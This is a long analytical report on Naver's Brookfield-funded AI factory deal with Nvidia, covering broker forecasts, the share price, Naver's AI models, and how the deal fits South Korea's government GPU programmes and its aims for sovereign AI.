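Kiwoom's two changes of rating mostly reflect Naver's share price. In June it lowered Naver from "Buy" to "Outperform" while raising its target. Naver's shares had closed at 279,000 won the day before, only 13% below the new target, and Kiwoom reserves "Buy" for shares it expects to rise at least 20% more than the market. By 13 August the shares had dropped to 226,500 won. In *프런티어 업체와 제휴 필요*, Kiwoom Securities (2026) restored the "Buy" rating and kept the same target, but cut its forecast of Naver's 2027 operating profit by 9.5%.

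Naver hopes to sell to organisations that want sovereign AI, meaning AI under their own country's control. Kiwoom still had doubts about customers. In June the analyst Kim Jin-gu noted that leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to expand their own data centres, and questioned whether Naver's revenue would last, Lee reported for Edaily. In August Kim expected most long-term demand to go to those companies and urged Naver to form close partnerships with them.

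Kiwoom nevertheless raised its valuation of the AI factory from 11.1 trillion won to 14.4 trillion, about 30% of its valuation of Naver as a whole. It assumed that 500,000 GPUs would be in use 75% of the time at $5 an hour each. That works out to revenue of 23.4 billion won per megawatt a year, which is within the range of the first contract, so the price assumption has held up so far.

The size assumption is much more doubtful, since nobody has agreed to fund the last 800 MW. Kiwoom expected a 5% margin in 2028, when Naver should reach 200 MW. If the business stopped growing at that point, Kiwoom's method would value it at about 1.4 trillion won, a tenth of the published figure.

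Hanwha was more optimistic in June. It thought Naver could choose among customers and get long contracts at good prices, and it compared Naver to CoreWeave. It also thought a 20% operating margin was achievable. The Asia Business Daily's account gives a five-year revenue target of 40 trillion won "each" for the existing business and the AI factory, but 40 trillion is probably the total for both, because even a full gigawatt would earn only 20 to 25 trillion won a year at the first contract's price.

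By August, Hanwha expected lower margins in the second half of 2026. *하반기 마진 압박 불가피하지만, AI DC가 열어줄 상방* (김 and 김, 2026) still kept the target at 300,000 won and forecast that operating profit would recover to about 2.6 trillion won in 2027. Margins then fell as predicted.

최 at DS Investment & Securities set the highest target in the table, arguing that Naver's shares would be revalued as soon as investors could see the AI factory's revenue. Naver has since announced a customer and a price, but the shares are far lower than they were in June.

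*Naver Allays Concerns Over AI Factory Funding* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July KB thought Brookfield and Nvidia would not have offered the money unless large customers were within reach. The first contract partly supports this, although it came more than three months later and covers only 20 MW. KB also assumed that Naver would avoid depreciation and interest costs, but that no longer holds for the group accounts.

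Revenue forecasts for the first years differ even more than the target prices. Kyobo Securities expected the AI factory to bring in 475 billion won in 2027 and 2.5 trillion in 2028, according to the news aggregator gmt8press's *Institution* (2026). Kiwoom forecast 2.3 trillion and 4.7 trillion for the same years. Kiwoom assumes that 100 MW will earn money throughout 2027, but Naver plans to reach that size only at the end of the year. If 55 MW ran for half of 2027 at the first contract's price, it would bring in 550 to 690 billion won, so Kyobo's forecast for that year looks more realistic.

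### The share price

Naver's shares reached 304,000 won during trading in June, when investors first heard about the AI factory. On 16 November they closed at 172,900 won, 43% lower and about 15% below the price Nvidia had paid ten days earlier.

Much of the last drop came just after Naver announced its first customer. The shares fell 6.4% on 12 November, the day of the announcement, and 5.1% the next day (Jun, 2026, *Naver shares slide on weak earnings, Nvidia leadership uncertainty*). Naver also published its third-quarter results on 12 November. Revenue rose 10.7% from a year earlier, but operating profit fell 20.9% to 451 billion won, about 8.5% less than analysts expected. Huang's resignation from Nvidia also worried investors, so the fall doesn't show what they thought of the contract.

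The AI factory had no equipment in service, so it did not cause the poor results. Naver had spent more on shopping, payments and computing for its existing services, and Kim Hee-cheol also mentioned the cost of sports rights. He expected the pressure on margins to ease in the fourth quarter, but Shinhan Securities expected it to continue.

성 found that ten of the 18 brokers that published reports between 12 and 18 November cut their target prices. Many still expected the shares to rise a long way. *17만원인데, 30만원은 간다며 사라?* (김, 2026), which covers those forecasts, reports that brokers lowered their profit estimates but predicted a recovery from 2027, when income from the first contract begins. 성 reports that the AI factory's margins are likely to improve substantially only in 2028, because Naver will receive equipment some time before customers start using it.

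An analyst at SK Securities thought that a large server order could give Naver more bargaining power with Nvidia, and that profits would improve as Naver filled more of its capacity. An analyst at Hyundai Motor Securities preferred to wait until the second quarter of 2027 to see how many orders Naver had received.

Foreign investors were less cautious. From November 1 to 18, they bought a net total of about 154 billion won of Naver's shares, more than for any other South Korean company, while individual investors sold a net 194 billion won.

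The weaker results matter because Naver's other businesses would have to cover any shortfall in the AI factory's payments. Fixed payments on 20 MW of idle capacity would cost about 312 billion won a year, more than two thirds of the whole group's third-quarter operating profit.

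## How does the deal fit Naver's own AI plans?

The deal mainly adds a new business alongside Naver's own AI products. Those products run largely on GPUs that Naver buys itself, while most of the AI factory appears to be meant for outside customers. Naver could still benefit from the factory, for example by using capacity that customers leave idle. But Naver is rebuilding its main language model on one of Nvidia's, so it increasingly depends on Nvidia for models as well as chips.

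### From buying GPUs to renting them out

Until this year Naver bought GPUs mainly for its own search, shopping and cloud services, though it also sold some computing. In November 2025, Kim Hee-cheol announced the plan to spend about 1 trillion won on facilities, which included GPU-as-a-service for public institutions and companies, asiae.co.kr reported. The AI factory is a much larger version of that business, and its first customer is a foreign AI company.

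Naver's own budget was already tight for the chips it expected. A few days before Kim spoke, Nvidia had announced it would supply Naver Cloud with more than 60,000 Blackwell GPUs. 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*, later valued 4,000 of Naver's GPUs at about 200 billion won, or about 50 million won each. At that price, 1 trillion won would buy 20,000 GPUs, and 60,000 would cost 3 trillion won.

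Selling shares to pay for the AI factory as well would have heavily diluted Naver's existing shareholders. Naver's market value had fallen to around 26 trillion won by 16 November, according to Jun, so raising Brookfield's 11.9 trillion won at that valuation would have meant issuing new shares worth almost half the company's market value. Under the Brookfield contract, AssetCo borrows most of the money instead.

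Naver also expects to invest nearly 1 trillion won in delivery services by 2030 through a new logistics subsidiary.

### What the third-quarter results show

Naver's third-quarter sales rose to 3.47 trillion won, its sixth quarterly record in a row, but operating profit fell 20.9% to 451.3 billion won, which cut its operating margin from 18.2% to 13%. Net profit fell 45.2%, according to IANS's *Naver Q3 operating profit down over 20 pc on AI investments* (2026). Chen (2026) also reported record sales and a lower profit for the second quarter in *Naver revenue hit a record in 2Q26*.

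Naver blamed investment in AI, including infrastructure, content and offline data, but higher marketing costs also contributed. Infrastructure costs rose 29.1%, partly because new computing equipment for internal use arrived, and marketing costs rose 32.3%, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원 [종합]*.

Infrastructure had cost Naver more than 200 billion won in every quarter since the third quarter of 2025, including 250.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Is AI investment slowing Naver's profits?* (Nam, 2026). A 29.1% increase from that range would be roughly 60 to 70 billion won, so infrastructure probably accounts for around a seventh of the rise of about 454 billion won in total operating expenses. Some AI spending, such as researchers' pay, would appear under other headings.

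An accounting change added about 25 billion won to Naver's third-quarter operating profit. In the second quarter the company began spreading the cost of its computing equipment over six years instead of five, which defers about 100 billion won of depreciation a year.

The costs will keep rising. Nam reports that Kyobo Securities expected Naver's depreciation to grow from 824 billion won in 2026 to 1.04 trillion in 2028. Kyobo made that forecast before the Brookfield contract, and it is too low to include all of AssetCo's equipment, which alone could add about 2.1 trillion won a year. Naver's existing AI services don't yet earn enough to offset much of this. An analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities expected new advertising, such as ads in Naver's AI search summaries, to bring in little before 2027.

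### The national model contest

HyperCLOVA X is Naver's family of language models. In December 2025 Naver released two new versions developed for the government's Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest that gives selected teams GPUs and data to build South Korean models (NAVER, 2025). One version had 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and handled text, images and sound. The other had 32 billion and specialised in reasoning.

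On 15 January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, leaving three of the original five. Naver Cloud passed the performance tests but failed the originality requirement. Its 32-billion-parameter model used a vision encoder from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers a language model can process. DigitalToday reported that Naver Cloud acknowledged using the Qwen encoder.

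The ministry objected that Naver Cloud had kept the encoders' existing weights, the parameter values produced by someone else's training, according to a transcript of its briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The rules required each team to reset the weights and train the model itself. The ministry did not object to open-source software as such. Naver later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry had already finished its evaluation.

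Naver failed to meet the contest's rules, which is poor evidence about the quality of its language models. The failure suggests Naver cared less than the ministry did about building every part itself.

Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete for a vacant place in the second round. It might have qualified by using its own encoder, according to Asia Business Daily. But The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that many people in the industry thought another attempt carried more risk than benefit. Kakao and NC AI also stayed out.

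The remaining teams' models still trail the leading foreign ones. In August the best of four South Korean entries scored 47 on an index of AI ability, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). That is about 75% of Claude Opus's score, while the contest's target was 95% of the best foreign performance.

### Building on Nvidia's model

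In June, Naver moved further from the ministry's idea of a national model. Nvidia announced that Naver was improving HyperCLOVA X by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of Nvidia's open models. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on new data, in this case Naver's own. It takes far less computing than training a model of the same size from scratch.

DigitalToday reported that the ministry's guidance for the contest had excluded models made by fine-tuning foreign ones. Naver's problem in January was its use of a borrowed encoder. If HyperCLOVA X were based on Nemotron, its main language model would be borrowed too.

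Naver has good commercial reasons to start from Nemotron. 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* reported in June that Naver Cloud was developing a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters, designed to do more with each token and compete with popular Chinese models. Nvidia had given about the same size for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so Naver's new model is probably the fine-tuned Nemotron. This approach would let Naver offer a model more than fifteen times larger than its 32-billion-parameter contest entry without paying for all of the original training.

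Using Nvidia's models makes Naver somewhat less independent. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화…"모델 독자성 유지 관건*, saw keeping Naver's models distinct as the main challenge of the partnership. Naver can run an open model on its own servers, so Nvidia could not easily take away a version that Naver already has. But Naver would have to rely on Nvidia for better versions or switch to another model. Naver has joined the Nemotron Coalition, which helps develop Nvidia's open models, and this may give it some influence over them.

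The ministry has continued to work with Naver, and in September it chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a national AI model for cybersecurity. The group plans to train two models, a defensive one based on HyperCLOVA X and an offensive one based on LG's EXAONE. Naver Cloud will contribute 4,000 of its own B200 GPUs, while the government and LG will each provide up to 256 GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Naver is supplying almost nine tenths of the chips, so its computing capacity has become one of its strengths in model projects too.

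### The agent app and search

In April, Naver closed Clova X, its general chatbot, and Cue:, an AI search service, both of which used HyperCLOVA X. It now puts AI into services people already use, according to Lee (2026), in *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*. AI Briefing summarises search results, AI Tab answers follow-up questions, and a shopping agent introduced in July helps users compare and buy products.

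There are signs that ads in AI Briefing could pay off. Naver told investors that they earned 30% more per click than ordinary search ads and led to purchases more than three times as often. Naver may have started with the most promising searches, so these results may not last as it adds more ads.

Naver's next product is a personal agent app that can shop and make bookings for its user. Naver promised it by the end of 2026, and 유 expected it in December. Naver had not released it by 6 December. The app will connect directly to Naver's shopping, maps and booking services. 이데일리 reported in November that it would also carry out tasks on other companies' sites, but 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 네이버·카카오도 전열 정비⋯AI 비서 주도권 경쟁 격화*, expected Naver to add outside partners gradually after the launch.

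An agent can need much more computing than a search summary, because it may run a model many times to finish one task. If the app becomes popular, Naver will need a lot of inference capacity, but that capacity may not come from Brookfield. Choi has said that Naver has an advantage over its rivals because it keeps users' data in its own data centres, which is a reason to run the app on Naver's own equipment.

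Competition may be a bigger problem for Naver than computing power. ChatGPT's mobile app had about 18.8 million monthly users in South Korea in October, 44% more than a year earlier, Lee reports. OpenAI has also opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying about $20 a month and is working with South Korean shops and a travel company. Naver's best defence is probably its record of searches, reviews and purchases, which a rival could not get by adding GPUs.

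### The world model and sales abroad

The Seoul World Model is meant to represent a real city so that AI can learn how streets and buildings look and fit together. Naver is building it from its own street-view images and Nvidia's Cosmos, a set of models for simulating the physical world. Such a model could help train delivery robots. Training the model takes large amounts of image data and computing, and Kim thought Naver might need another 1 trillion won of GPUs for this sort of work.

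Naver already sells related services in Saudi Arabia, where it builds digital twins, or virtual copies of cities. In October it began testing a map-based service across the country, and it hopes to add delivery robots later, 정 reports. These projects helped raise third-quarter sales by 15.9% in the division that includes Naver's overseas businesses.

Naver also wants to build sovereign AI models with governments and local companies abroad, according to DigitalToday (2026). NVIDIA presented the Nemotron-based HyperCLOVA X as a starting point for this work in Europe and the Middle East. The customer would get a model adapted to its language and run under its own rules, but would still depend on an underlying American model. Naver would contribute local data, training skill and operations. A government could hire another company to fine-tune the same open model, so Naver may find it hard to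 charge much for the model alone.

Some of these customers might also rent computing from Naver. Those with strict rules on where data may go would want the computing in their own country, so GPUs at Sejong would be of limited use to them.

### How much will Naver use itself?

It is uncertain how much of the AI factory, if any, Naver will keep for its own models and services. Nvidia's June announcement says Naver will use Nvidia's technology for both its models and its data centre business, but does not specify how the capacity will be split between them.

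The evidence suggests that Naver will use only a small share of the GPUs itself. It is still buying equipment for internal use, and the cybersecurity project will run mainly on chips it already owns. The contract with Brookfield also suits outside customers better, because AssetCo's fee depends on revenue. Naver would earn no outside revenue by running its own search engine on the GPUs, so the companies would need to agree on an internal price. Brookfield would want that price to be close to the market price.

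If a customer left and Naver Cloud had to keep paying for 20 MW of idle equipment, it could move some of Naver's search or agent work there and buy fewer new chips. The payments, about 312 billion won a year, would equal roughly a quarter to a third of Naver's current infrastructure costs, so Naver might be able to absorb one such tranche. It could not absorb all 200 MW, because those payments would be more than twice its current infrastructure costs.

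### Does renting out computing help Naver's AI?

Naver presents the AI factory as part of a wider AI strategy. In July, Lee Hae-jin promised that it would help to "foster a sovereign AI ecosystem", according to NAVER. The claim has some merit, because Naver Cloud will learn to run much larger clusters, and bigger orders could get Naver better prices from Nvidia. If the business makes money, it could also pay for research that search and shopping can no longer fund as easily.

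But these benefits are indirect. The first customer can use Naver's chips without using HyperCLOVA X, and Naver Cloud is also working with other model makers. Mistral's *NAVER Cloud* describes a partnership to bring the French company's manufacturing AI to South Korean factories. Selling several companies' models makes sense for a cloud provider, even if some compete with its own. Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yoo-won, said the industry is moving from models to "inference-centric AI factories", DigitalToday reported.

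Naver is still developing its own AI. By October it was building specialised models for defence, security and manufacturing and continuing its work on world models, ZDNet Korea reported. But it seems to be giving up on building a leading general model entirely by itself, which is more expensive. That would reduce its need for huge training clusters just as it gains access to far more GPUs, so the AI factory is more likely to be mainly a rental business.

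How much the deal changes Naver depends on how far the computing business expands. At the first contract's price, a full 200 MW would bring in 4 to 5 trillion won a year, about a quarter of the group's sales if its other businesses stayed at their third-quarter level. The share of profit would be smaller. Kiwoom's forecasts for 2028 imply that the AI factory would make an operating profit of about 235 billion won, roughly a tenth of what the whole group earned in 2025. At 200 MW, Naver would still be mainly a search and shopping company, but at a full gigawatt, renting out computing would bring in more than everything else it sells.

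## What does the deal add to South Korea's AI plans?

The deal would pay for an AI factory with five times the power of the first stage of the government's own national computing centre. It has a binding funding contract, unlike the far larger plan that SK Group and Nvidia announced at the same summit in July. But "sovereign AI" describes the factory's operator better than its users, because the companies do not appear to have promised any of the capacity to Korean users, and the only announced customer is American.

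### What the government is buying

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The government is buying GPUs for existing data centres and building a new national centre as part of a computing programme it calls the "AI highway".

The Ministry of Science and ICT pays cloud companies to buy, install and run GPUs, then allocates most of them to Korean companies, universities and public projects. It spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs in 2025 and budgeted 2.08 trillion won for another 9,704 in 2026 (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). Naver Cloud will host 4,120 of the newer GPUs, more than Samsung SDS or Elice Group, the other two companies chosen.

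Those chips have begun to arrive, including the first Vera Rubin systems, according to 이데일리's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026). The 19,000 GPUs in the headline are this year's purchases expressed as an equivalent number of B200s, an older model, which roughly doubles the count. The government plans to provide 16,832 GPUs to Korean industry in 2027, according to 이's *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (2026). That total probably combines chips from both years' purchases, so adding it to them would count chips twice.

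Only 51.8% of the 10,104 older GPUs that the state had allocated were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The government now plans to reassign underused GPUs to other projects. The low use suggests that Korean demand may not fill the AI factory, but the evidence is weak because the state spread its GPUs over 215 projects, some of which may have started slowly.

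In July the ministry was discussing a further 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for 2027, which would cost about 4 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*. A ministry official said nothing was final, and an industry source doubted that enough data centre space would be available. At Naver Cloud's 3.3 to 4 kW per GPU, these chips would need 33 to 40 MW. Naver has contracts for more than 200 MW. If much of that is in South Korea, the AI factory may be adding to the shortage of data centre space.

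Construction of the National AI Computing Center began on 3 August in Haenam, a county in the far south-west. The government and a Samsung SDS-led consortium that includes Naver Cloud set up a company to build and run it. The centre should have 15,000 GPUs by 2028, and some computing will be available from a Samsung SDS site in 2027, according to *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026). The centre will start with 40 MW of power and later double that, and the target is 50,000 GPUs by 2030, according to *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공* (한, 2026).

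The centre's budget of 2.4 trillion won looks too small for that target. The ministry's 2026 purchase works out at about 214 million won per GPU, so 50,000 would cost 10.7 trillion. Even the first 15,000 would cost 3.2 trillion, unless the centre uses cheaper chips.

At the state's price, Brookfield's $9 billion would buy Naver roughly 56,000 to 61,000 GPUs, depending on the exchange rate. That is well short of the 100,000 in Nvidia's summit notes but close to the number that Naver Cloud's room designs imply. Most of the state's chips are B300s, and the ministry's proposed 2027 budget suggests that Vera Rubin chips cost more, which would make 100,000 even harder to afford.

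### Nvidia's 260,000 GPUs

During the APEC summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs.

| Recipient | GPUs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Up to 50,000 | Computing for Korean companies and researchers |
| Samsung Electronics | More than 50,000 | Chip manufacturing and robots |
| SK Group | More than 50,000 | Chip research, manufacturing and cloud services |
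| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Factories and self-driving cars |
| Naver Cloud | More than 60,000 | Business services and physical AI |

About 81% of the GPUs came from companies' own announced plans, according to figures from the lawmaker Choi Hyung-du reported by 한 (2026) in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*. That matches the four companies' combined 210,000. The government counted its own GPUs as secured once it ordered them, even if they had not arrived. By July, it had secured more than 30,000 in two years, about three fifths of its share.

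Bae said after a meeting on 13 November that Nvidia had reaffirmed the plan, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026). This offers some reassurance that Nvidia is willing to supply the chips, but the companies still have to buy them.

### Do Naver's 100,000 GPUs include the earlier 60,000?

Neither Naver nor Nvidia appears to have said whether the plans for 60,000 and 100,000 chips overlap. They are probably mostly separate, because they involve different chips for different purposes. The 60,000 were Blackwell GPUs, including the RTX PRO 6000, for Naver's work on sovereign and physical AI. Nvidia's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* describes the 100,000 as part of an AI factory built on Vera Rubin, and Naver will rent most of that capacity to others.

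The two plans could still overlap, because the AI factory will also use Blackwell B300s. If the whole first 55 MW used B300s and Naver counted them towards the earlier plan, the overlap would be about 27,500 GPUs at Nvidia's ratio of 2 kW per GPU. The plans would then total about 132,500 GPUs instead of 160,000.

Naver also had GPUs before either plan. In *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, Martin described the 60,000 as an addition to Naver's existing equipment. Some of the 60,000 may now be among the roughly 100,000 GPUs that Naver already runs, so adding up all three figures could count the same chips twice.

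### Contracts and letters of intent

The AI factory's $9 billion budget is more than three times what the government set aside for GPUs in 2025 and 2026 combined. SK's plans are much larger but less certain.

| Project | Planned size | First computing | Funding | What is firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State GPU purchases, 2025 and 2026 | 22,704 GPUs | Already running | 3.58 trillion won of public money | First chips in use, newer ones arriving |
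| National AI Computing Center | 40 MW, then 80 MW | 2027, from another site | 2.4 trillion won, public and private | Construction has begun |
| Naver's AI factory | 200 MW in 2028, later 1 GW | First half of 2027 | Up to $9 billion through Brookfield | Funding for the first 200 MW and a customer for about 20 MW |
| SK Telecom's AI factory with Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | 2027 | Part of a plan worth more than $500 billion | Letters of intent |
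| SK Telecom's data centre with Anthropic | Around 1 GW | Not announced | Not announced | Memorandum of understanding |

The SK plan's $500 billion is a poor comparison for Brookfield's $9 billion because it covers both the AI factory and a long-term supply of memory chips from SK hynix (NVIDIA, 2026). At Naver's $45 million per megawatt, 2 GW would cost about $90 billion, less than a fifth of the total. Much of the rest is probably for Nvidia's memory purchases from SK, which would be income for South Korea rather than investment in its data centres.

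The same problem affects the summit's $950 billion total, reported by Nam (2026) in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*. That total includes a $200 billion semiconductor partnership between Samsung and the American chip company Broadcom. Naver's $10 billion was only about 1% of the total, but a contract now covers most of that money.

SK's memorandum with the American AI company Anthropic is for a gigawatt-class data centre in South Korea, according to *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026). The data centre may overlap with the 2 GW planned with Nvidia. Naver's first 200 MW will be a small part of the country's AI computing by the early 2030s if SK carries out even half of its plans on time, but it could be one of the largest parts if SK's talks stall.

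### How much of the AI factory is Korean?

Lee Hae-jin, Nvidia and Brookfield used the word "sovereign" when they presented the project in July. Some parts of the project fit that description much better than others.

| Part | Korean | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Location | GAK Sejong and probably some rented buildings | Some of the later capacity |
| Operator | Naver Cloud | Nvidia supplies the design and some of the software |
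| Equipment owner | None | Brookfield's side |
| Money for the equipment | Loans arranged by KB Kookmin, about 85% | Probably Brookfield's fund, about 15% |
| Chips | Probably some of the memory | Nvidia's GPUs |
| Announced customers | None | An American inference company |

More of the money comes from South Korea than a reader might assume from Brookfield's name. If AssetCo defaulted, the South Korean banks would probably have a claim on the equipment before Brookfield did.

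The share of the project located in South Korea may shrink as it grows. 정 reported in July that the 100 MW planned for the end of 2027 would include infrastructure abroad, and Naver has not published how it will divide the full gigawatt between South Korea and other countries.

### Why Korean operation might be enough

If the United States stopped selling Nvidia's chips to South Korea, the GPUs already installed in Sejong would keep working. Naver Cloud would still have the staff to run them, and Korean courts and regulators would still have authority over the site. A country that rents all its computing from abroad could lose access much faster.

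Having a Korean operator also helps protect data. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American cloud companies may have to give US authorities data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A Korean hospital or ministry that used Naver Cloud would be much less exposed to this than one that used an American provider, even though both services would run on Nvidia's GPUs.

No country makes every part of an AI data centre by itself. Nvidia depends on Korean memory, and Huang said at the summit that the company could not have built its AI supercomputers without the high-bandwidth memory invented in South Korea. Even American data centres would not count as "sovereign" if the term required a wholly domestic supply chain.

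The South Korean government seems to accept this for computing. Its own programme buys Nvidia GPUs, and in 2026 it opened the bidding to foreign companies, according to *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* (최, 2026). The ministry was much stricter about models when it removed Naver Cloud from the national model contest over a borrowed component.

South Korea may also have to accept foreign money and customers to build at this scale, and an American customer's payments help employ Korean workers who know how to run large clusters.

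### Why it might not be

Korean companies can't use computing capacity that Naver has already sold to an American company. In a shortage, GPUs in Sejong could serve foreign users for four or five years while a Korean start-up had no right to use any of them. Naver Cloud is Korean, but it would still have to honour its contracts.

Foreign companies and the US government will also make some of the most important decisions about the equipment. Nvidia decides when Naver gets new chips, and the US government can restrict their export. Installed chips would keep working after a sudden ban, but within a few years they would be far behind the newest ones. The published terms also do not prevent AssetCo from selling the GPUs or moving them abroad after Naver Cloud's six years of payments.

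If much of the expansion happens abroad, Korean law will not protect that capacity either. Those sites could earn money for Naver without improving South Korea's access to computing.

The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. Having a Korean operator gives good protection against a foreign provider handing over data or cutting off service, but little against a shortage, when access depends on who has reserved the capacity. In a shortage, a guaranteed share for Korean users would be more useful than Korean ownership of the GPUs.

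The July announcement doesn't set a share of the computing for South Korea or the United States. NVIDIA describes the expansion as a source of computing for AI companies in both countries. Kim reported that Naver's long-term aim was a national computing platform for businesses, industry and government, but Naver could meet that aim by selling to anyone who pays. The state has made a firmer promise. Its programmes allocate GPUs to Korean projects, and the Haenam centre is supposed to offer companies and researchers reasonable prices.

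### What the state has given Naver

The government has backed the project politically, most visibly when President Lee Jae-myung attended the San Francisco summit. But neither the government nor Naver appears to have announced any tax breaks, cheap electricity or special permits for the AI factory, or any conditions on who may use it.

Public money does support other Naver work, including at the same site. In April regulators approved the 400 billion won loan for expanding GAK Sejong. In June, Naver Cloud disclosed that its part in the state GPU programme had given it rights to use 1,576 GPUs, worth 245.7 billion won (정, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU사업서 사용권 1576장 확보*). These rights are probably part of its payment for hosting the state's chips.

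If the expanded site also serves the AI factory, public lending will have helped Naver supply foreign customers. The government could reasonably have asked for some reserved capacity in return. But counting the whole loan as a subsidy for the Brookfield deal would be misleading, because the loan came first and had other stated purposes.

The Haenam centre has had more direct government help than Naver's project. The state is an investor, the science ministry plans to help the centre find users and funding, and the county processed its permits within a month. Naver's project has to rely mainly on banks and customers, which costs taxpayers less but gives the government less say over how the computing is used.

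### Electricity and regional benefit

Running 200 MW constantly would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or roughly 0.3% of South Korea's consumption of around 550 terawatt-hours. That is manageable nationally, though it could strain a local grid. Naver's full gigawatt and SK's two gigawatts would together use nearly 5% if all three gigawatts were located in South Korea, so the objection over electricity is much stronger against the combined plans than against this contract.

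One of the government's main arguments for Haenam is that it will benefit the region. The project's supporters estimate that building the centre will create about 20,000 jobs and more than 6 trillion won of economic activity. Both figures look optimistic for a two-storey building with a 2.4 trillion won budget, especially if much of the money is spent on imported GPUs.

Sejong is also outside the Seoul area, so the AI factory does a little to spread investment around the country. It is unlikely to bring many permanent jobs, because data centres employ few people relative to their cost.

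### Dependence on Nvidia

The controversy around Jensen Huang made South Korea's dependence on Nvidia a political issue in November. Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, asked whether the country would still get its GPUs, and the science ministry expected them to arrive as contracted, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 젠슨황 논란에 "한국 GPU 확보 차질 없을 것"*. Huang has since returned, but South Korea still relies on Nvidia for most of its planned AI computing.

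South Korea has some influence over Nvidia through its memory chips, but SK hynix and Samsung hold that influence and have their own sales to protect. Naver buys from Nvidia and has much less to bargain with.

The government plans to run AI tools for civil servants on Korean-made neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, and compare their performance and cost with those of GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. The Haenam centre will also have an area for testing Korean AI chips, and those that perform well could move into commercial service there.

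Naver's AI factory, by contrast, uses Nvidia's GPUs, site design and management software. That should make the factory faster to build, but make it harder to switch suppliers later. Naver does not appear to have announced plans to use Korean processors in it.
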